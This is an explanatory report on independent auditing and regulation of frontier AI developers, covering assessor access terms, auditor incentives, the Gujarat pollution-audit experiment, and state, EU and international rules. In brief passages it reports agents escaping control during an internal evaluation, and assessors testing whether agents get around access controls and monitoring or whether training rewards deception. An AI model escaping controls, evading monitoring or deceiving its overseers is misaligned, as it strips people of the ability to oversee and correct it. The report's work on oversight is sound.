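An audit can become misleading within days if the developer changes a model or a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore match the timing of checks to how fast each part of the company changes. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would lead to an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of systems in use and alert the auditor when either moved outside the audited conditions.

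The certificate would automatically become invalid if those conditions changed materially, but the industry has not agreed on which changes are material. If every small update cancelled the certificate, it would rarely be valid, while a looser rule could leave it valid after a dangerous change.

The audit report would state the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any reservations. Before publication, the company could correct factual errors and add evidence. The auditor would keep a record of the company's objections, so that an overseer could later see whether the company had corrected a mistake or softened a finding.

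### Who controls scope, timing and publication?

Developers describe outside assessment more narrowly. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which presents the practices of the industry group's members, lists three functions for it. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its methods and reasoning. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, though they are then mainly helping the developer and may not be checking its claims. Under this approach, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes. The paper explicitly leaves out wider audits.

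OpenAI gave assessors a larger role in September 2026, when it published four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that one area is the company's safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception. Another area is the company's safeguards, which assessors would try to break with grey-box access. OpenAI also wants assessors to test how agents deal with access controls and monitoring under realistic conditions.

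Under the principles, a developer would have time to fix a problem before assessors publish it, and could ask for redactions. A delay is sensible if the finding describes a weakness that attackers could use. It is much harder to justify if the finding is that managers ignored their own policy, because publishing it early would not help an attacker.

After the Hugging Face breach, METR investigated the agents' behaviour. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents an investigation of that incident as part of its earlier work with outside evaluators. In its August 2026 report, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, so its investigators evidently saw a good deal of non-public material. The count doesn't establish who selected that material or who could withhold the findings. Those terms can matter a great deal. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on a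 separate evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, before publication.

Both companies promised closer access that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so trusted outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get access close to that of employees.

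METR has the top tier of access. Six of its staff have offices at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, and compares the team to inspectors who work permanently inside large banks.

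OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and on agreed terms of access. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi writes that its role looks much like contract work. That role is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's third function than to an audit.

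Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out terms for embedded evaluations. The table compares these terms with those of two Anthropic arrangements.

| Assessor | Scope and access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad internal access, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Began by 15 October 2026 | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
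| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | One review, after which Anthropic may widen access | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests and a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

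On these terms, METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. It still falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access to every model, including its architecture. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

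OpenAI's pilots are narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also spoke then of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, replies that assessors receive deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen, and it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

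The sharpest criticism concerns assessors' contact with employees. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. Apollo can publish what it learns in these interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

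These rules would make the claim about biological tests hard to check. The person who knows about an untested model might not be on the approved list, and an assessor bound by Transluce's terms could not publish results about a model used only internally. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could act on a problem the public never hears about.

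## Who checks and pays the auditors?

Even an auditor with full access may have a reason to withhold bad news, because reporting it may lose them the next contract. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets among the fields that work this way. AI developers also choose their outside assessors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in autumn 2026.

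Conflicts of interest can matter even when an auditor takes no bribe. Koivula and Tlaie describe milder pressures, such as depending on regular work from one developer, holding its shares or hoping for a job there.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants hired and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not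 taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this market for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
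- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

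Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors did not expect. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors had also reported 73 percent of readings just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. If plants had really been aiming for that range, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, but they found only 19 percent of readings there.

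| Measure | Plant hires its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |

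The reform therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Many of them still exceeded the limit, so the share of compliant readings hardly rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell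 to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pay may have mattered, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. The regulator later adopted parts of the design. It issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and set fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

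### What carries over to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The finding about incentives is still relevant to AI, because the same audit firms gave different answers when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them. False reports were common under the old system even though it already had certified auditors, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence. Governments are now considering these tools for AI.

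Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI testing. Two competent people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two competent AI evaluators may get different scores because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A bonus for matching a second tester could then punish an auditor who found something new. Back-checks would work better for facts that leave a record, such as whether a developer ran a test before release. They could also work for repeat tests if the developer kept the exact model version, settings and logs.

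Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier developer, and several specialise in one risk, such as biology. A scheme could still choose at random among the assessors qualified for a particular job, or at least have someone other than the developer choose the assessor.

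Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants that filed audits. An accurate AI audit may achieve much less if nobody can act on it.

### Two audits that failed

The American energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. An Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm removed him from the account after Enron complained. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that Andersen deliberately ignored problems to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

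American lawmakers responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies continued to pay for their own audits.

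The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women received PIP implants. Under European law, PIP had hired a private certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to approve its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. It did not examine the implants or PIP's business records, which could have shown what the company was buying. The French regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

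The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

Andersen had seen signs of trouble and had a financial reason to play them down, so it might have helped if someone else had paid the firm. TÜV Rheinland mainly failed to look in the right place. An AI auditor would make the equivalent mistake if it certified a developer from its policies and prepared interviews alone. Better funding would not correct that mistake, but surprise checks and wider access could.

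### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a special status for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for a wider group.

Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish application requirements, selection criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

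An IVO must not be controlled by the company it assesses or depend on it for operations or management. The company may pay the IVO reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This would prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different IVO next time, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

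AB 1405 has more force. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary test of a model's abilities may therefore fall outside it. Registered auditors must:

- refuse an audit if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie
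- refuse to assess their own work, such as a control they designed for the company
- keep staff off an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months
- state what they could not assess and where the evidence had gaps
- keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years

Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditing firms are barred from punishing employees who report it. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

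Both bills became milder in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because passing an audit now gives them a weaker legal defence.

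A later version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, reports that Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. The philanthropy Omidyar Network supported it because the state would set goals for AI systems and qualified experts would check whether the systems met them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final law replaced the commission with the agency and working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This addresses the Chamber's objection, but the state no longer has to write its own standards, and the agency will identify existing ones instead.

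An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text only forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The bill's start date also moved from 2027 to 2029.

The Chamber and three technology associations opposed AB 1405, arguing in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with too few standards, professional rules and resources. The committee instead concluded from the letter that the missing framework was the main obstacle to compulsory audits, which is a reason to build the framework first.

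The agency expected the 2025 draft to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If it had to recover $5 million a year from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000, which could exclude small research groups.

Reactions to the signing were mostly favourable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CIO Dive, sees the laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI welcomed them but would prefer federal rules. The laws should make it easier to identify qualified auditors and punish dishonest ones, but in most cases companies will still be able to choose and pay their own auditors.

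### Accreditation in Singapore and under ISO rules

GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation planned to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, will assess whether private firms have the technical skill to test AI systems in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring, and publish a list of those that do.

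The programme grew out of a trial that began in February 2025 and has tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. That gives the foundation practical experience with ordinary business systems, including some agents, but this experience is less relevant to a frontier developer's most dangerous models. Accredited firms will also get help meeting potential customers. This could attract more testers, but they would still have to win work from the companies whose systems they test.

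ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such certifiers. Certifiers must have auditors who understand AI and must allow enough time for each audit. The time rule addresses a weakness seen in Gujarat, where competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. The general standard bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems, which would rule out Andersen's mix of auditing and consulting.

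National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules, partly by reviewing files and watching auditors at work. This makes certifiers answerable to someone besides their client. But auditors take more care when an accreditor is watching, whereas the colleges in Gujarat repeated the measurements without warning.

### Who should pay?

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main danger |
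|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange | The auditor fears losing the client |
| A levy or pooled fund | The fund | No direct payment from developer to auditor | Developers may weaken the fund together |
| Government | A public body | Testing can continue without a paying client | Budgets and political aims change |
| An insurer | The insurer, or the customer from an approved list | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Harm outside the policy gets little attention |

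Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pool. They estimate this payment at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would select the assessors, pay them from the pool, and replace any assessor who had worked with the same developer for a set period. Even $10 million should cover a deep audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars a year at their two highest assurance levels.

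The fund would need protection from its contributors, because developers all benefit from cheap, undemanding audits even though they compete with one another. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, start the fund, so the independence of its managers would matter a great deal. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a developer could not stop paying after a critical report.

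Government funding removes the auditor's commercial tie to the developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States already test models at public expense. But public funding does not guarantee good checks. Gujarat's court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing, and a government may also go easy on a developer it regards as a national asset. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has asked for either public or pooled funding, and possibly a licensing system for evaluators.

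Who chooses the auditor matters as much as who pays. Duflo and colleagues expected that paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little without random assignment, because plants could still have looked for a friendly auditor. A developer could even pay its auditor directly with limited harm if a public body chose the auditor and set the fee in advance.

### Insurance and AIUC-1

Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they pay for some of the failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, used this idea in 2025 when it introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses use for tasks such as answering customers. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent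 leak data or do something harmful. A certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter, and can help the company get insurance against losses its agent causes.

An insurer can estimate the cost of mistakes such as a shop's AI agent promising customers refunds they are not entitled to. It also learns from claims, so a lenient audit would soon cost it money. This incentive for strict audits is much weaker for a biological attack or a loss of control over a frontier model, because insurers have no useful claims history for such events and the damage could far exceed the maximum payout. An insurer can also exclude these dangers from the policy, which does nothing to make the model safer.

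AIUC has its own conflict of interest because it writes the standard and does business with the companies that want to pass. It may lose customers if certificates are too hard to get. Requiring the insurer to bear a substantial part of any loss would give it a reason to keep the standard demanding.

### The shortage of assessors

Better incentives won't help if too few people can do the work. Frontier assessors need to understand how models behave, how attackers work and how large companies make decisions. Many people with the right technical experience gained it at the developers they would assess. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked there before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute.

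Such moves bring useful knowledge, since a former employee may know which internal records to ask for and when an answer sounds rehearsed. The risk is greater when an assessor hopes to join the company later, because a harsh report could hurt their chances of being hired. California's final law leaves this gap open, because an auditor can begin job talks as soon as their part in the audit ends. The abandoned 12-month ban would have closed the gap, but specialists might have refused audit work that ruled out the best-paid employers in the field.

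Higher pay may help attract enough auditors. In Gujarat, the reformed system offered auditors well above the usual price, and more volunteered than it could use. AI assessors will take longer to train than pollution auditors, but a steady income from a levy or public budget would let small organisations hire and train people without depending on one developer.

Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. This creates a further problem, because a former OpenAI employee who still holds shares in the company would have a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and harsh with Anthropic. AB 1405's rule on financial interests seems broad enough to cover both cases, but applying it strictly before 2029 would leave even fewer potential auditors.

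## Which requirements are law, and are the voluntary ones kept?

Frontier developers now have binding safety duties in the European Union, California, China and South Korea, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these laws require developers to manage and report on certain risks, but leave most of the checking to the developers themselves. Illinois, however, will require an annual outside audit from 2028. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

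### The laws in December 2026

| Law | Covers | Main duties | Outside check | Enforcer and penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risks | Document the model; for systemic risks, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | No, but the Commission can test a model or appoint experts to do so | European Commission, through its AI Office; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
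| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and critical incidents | No, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
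| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Publish and annually update a plan for catastrophic risks | Yes, an independent audit every year | Attorney general; civil penalties | Audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public in China | Control training data and output; assess and register services that could influence public opinion | The regulator reviews those services before launch | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; suspension of the service, and fines under related laws | August 2023 |
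| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models and providers of high-impact systems | Assess and reduce risks; inform users; label generated content | No | Ministry of Science and ICT; up to 30 million won (about $20,000), with fines on hold for at least a year | January 2026 |

The maximum fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea.

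California's law, SB 53, has become the American model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that acting early might have entrenched bad rules, while waiting might have left people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it.

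Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, so the attorney general can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The Carnegie report still recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

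The state laws face a possible federal challenge. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* describes a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

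China's measures don't apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, so they wouldn't cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which agents escaped during an internal evaluation. The EU Code and SB 53 do address some risks from internal use.

### What a developer gains by signing the EU Code

The AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that refuse to sign the Code. Article 55 sets broad duties for models with systemic risks. For example, it requires "state of the art" evaluation but does not specify how long testers need or which version of the model they should see. The Code fills in such details, and the Commission confirmed in August 2025 that following it is an adequate way to show compliance.

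The main benefit of signing the Code is simpler dealings with the regulator. The AI Office concentrates on whether a signatory follows the Code, so the company doesn't have to defend its own method of complying. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the AI Office can still ask a signatory for documents, test its model and find that the company has broken the law.

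A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same duties. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta refused to sign in 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

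A company that refuses to sign the Code gains some freedom. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. Article 55 doesn't expressly require them, so a non-signatory could argue that its own testers are good enough. But it would have to persuade the AI Office without an agreed text to support its choice.

### Enforcement so far

No fines are publicly known yet under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026 and can begin with confidential questions. If those fail, it can demand access to a model, including its source code, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

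California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents. An earlier dispute shows that a case under SB 53 might depend on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then called for extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. A company with a vague framework is harder to prosecute, so a law of this kind may encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless the state requires detail.

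Chinese regulators enforce their rules more routinely, since many services must register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. The campaign targeted problems such as unregistered services, face-swapping tools and missing labels, so it is little evidence of how China would handle a model that could help someone make a weapon.

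### The American review before release

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, officials had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

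The White House had planned to sign a similar order in May but called off the ceremony. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures had lobbied against it overnight (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft allowed 90 days for the review, rather than 30. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 listed in the EU Code as suitable for most evaluations, so the shorter period is defensible if the testers get all of it. A larger weakness is that the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in biology.

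Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary review was in practice a compulsory licence. He pointed out that within weeks of the order, the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who decided, knew what a developer had to do to gain approval. He expected the officials to keep refusing approval until they had a standard.

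He adds that such delays are expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Developers also learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale use, which a restricted release cannot provide.

The government's position is that no licence is required. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended the same approach in September, saying the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

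Both sides may be right, because a company can have a legal right to refuse and still be afraid to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over early access against companies it was in conflict with.

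Ball's examples show that government pressure can hold back a release, but not that the June order was the legal basis for it. His prediction proved too pessimistic, because OpenAI began releasing Astra, a more capable model than GPT-5.6, in September.

Later events have given more support to his complaint about unknown criteria. Officials finished the review framework by the August deadline, but Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. If the text stays unpublished, companies that were not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but that reason wouldn't justify hiding the procedure, the safeguards it expects or a developer's options after a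 refusal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

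Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a weak control works as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text doesn't name a common auditor or test method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

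The September text had no deadlines. Officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing controls on how models behave and which systems they can access |
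| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls; "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether each company has named an auditor. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without settled criteria. Neither the accord's four commitments nor the December milestones require a company to publish what its auditor finds.

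### The Paris call

The Paris call of 9 November 2026 has broader aims and more countries behind it. Published lists of signatories differ. BetaKit and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) both report six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the US did not sign.

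Some of the promises are specific. Developers agree to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

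The commitment to outside testing is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites outside testers on its own terms could reasonably claim that it doesn't need to change anything.

The declaration also promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In the EU this mostly repeats existing legal duties, and in a country without such standards it has little effect until the authorities adopt some. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc points out that the signatories did not agree on limits for risk.

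### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary commitments comes from older pledges, and it is mixed. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 onwards. They used a rubric based on the commitments to score each company on public evidence that it had met them. In their 2025 results, OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent.

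These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with good but secret security could receive a zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, where publishing details might help a thief. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for a low score on commitments meant to inform the public, such as reporting a model's abilities and limitations.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are simpler to check, because companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Soon after the summit, METR counted 12 published frameworks, when 20 companies had joined. One of the 12 was a draft from xAI. The company promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline in May and published it in August.

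Reports on individual models were also late or missing in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

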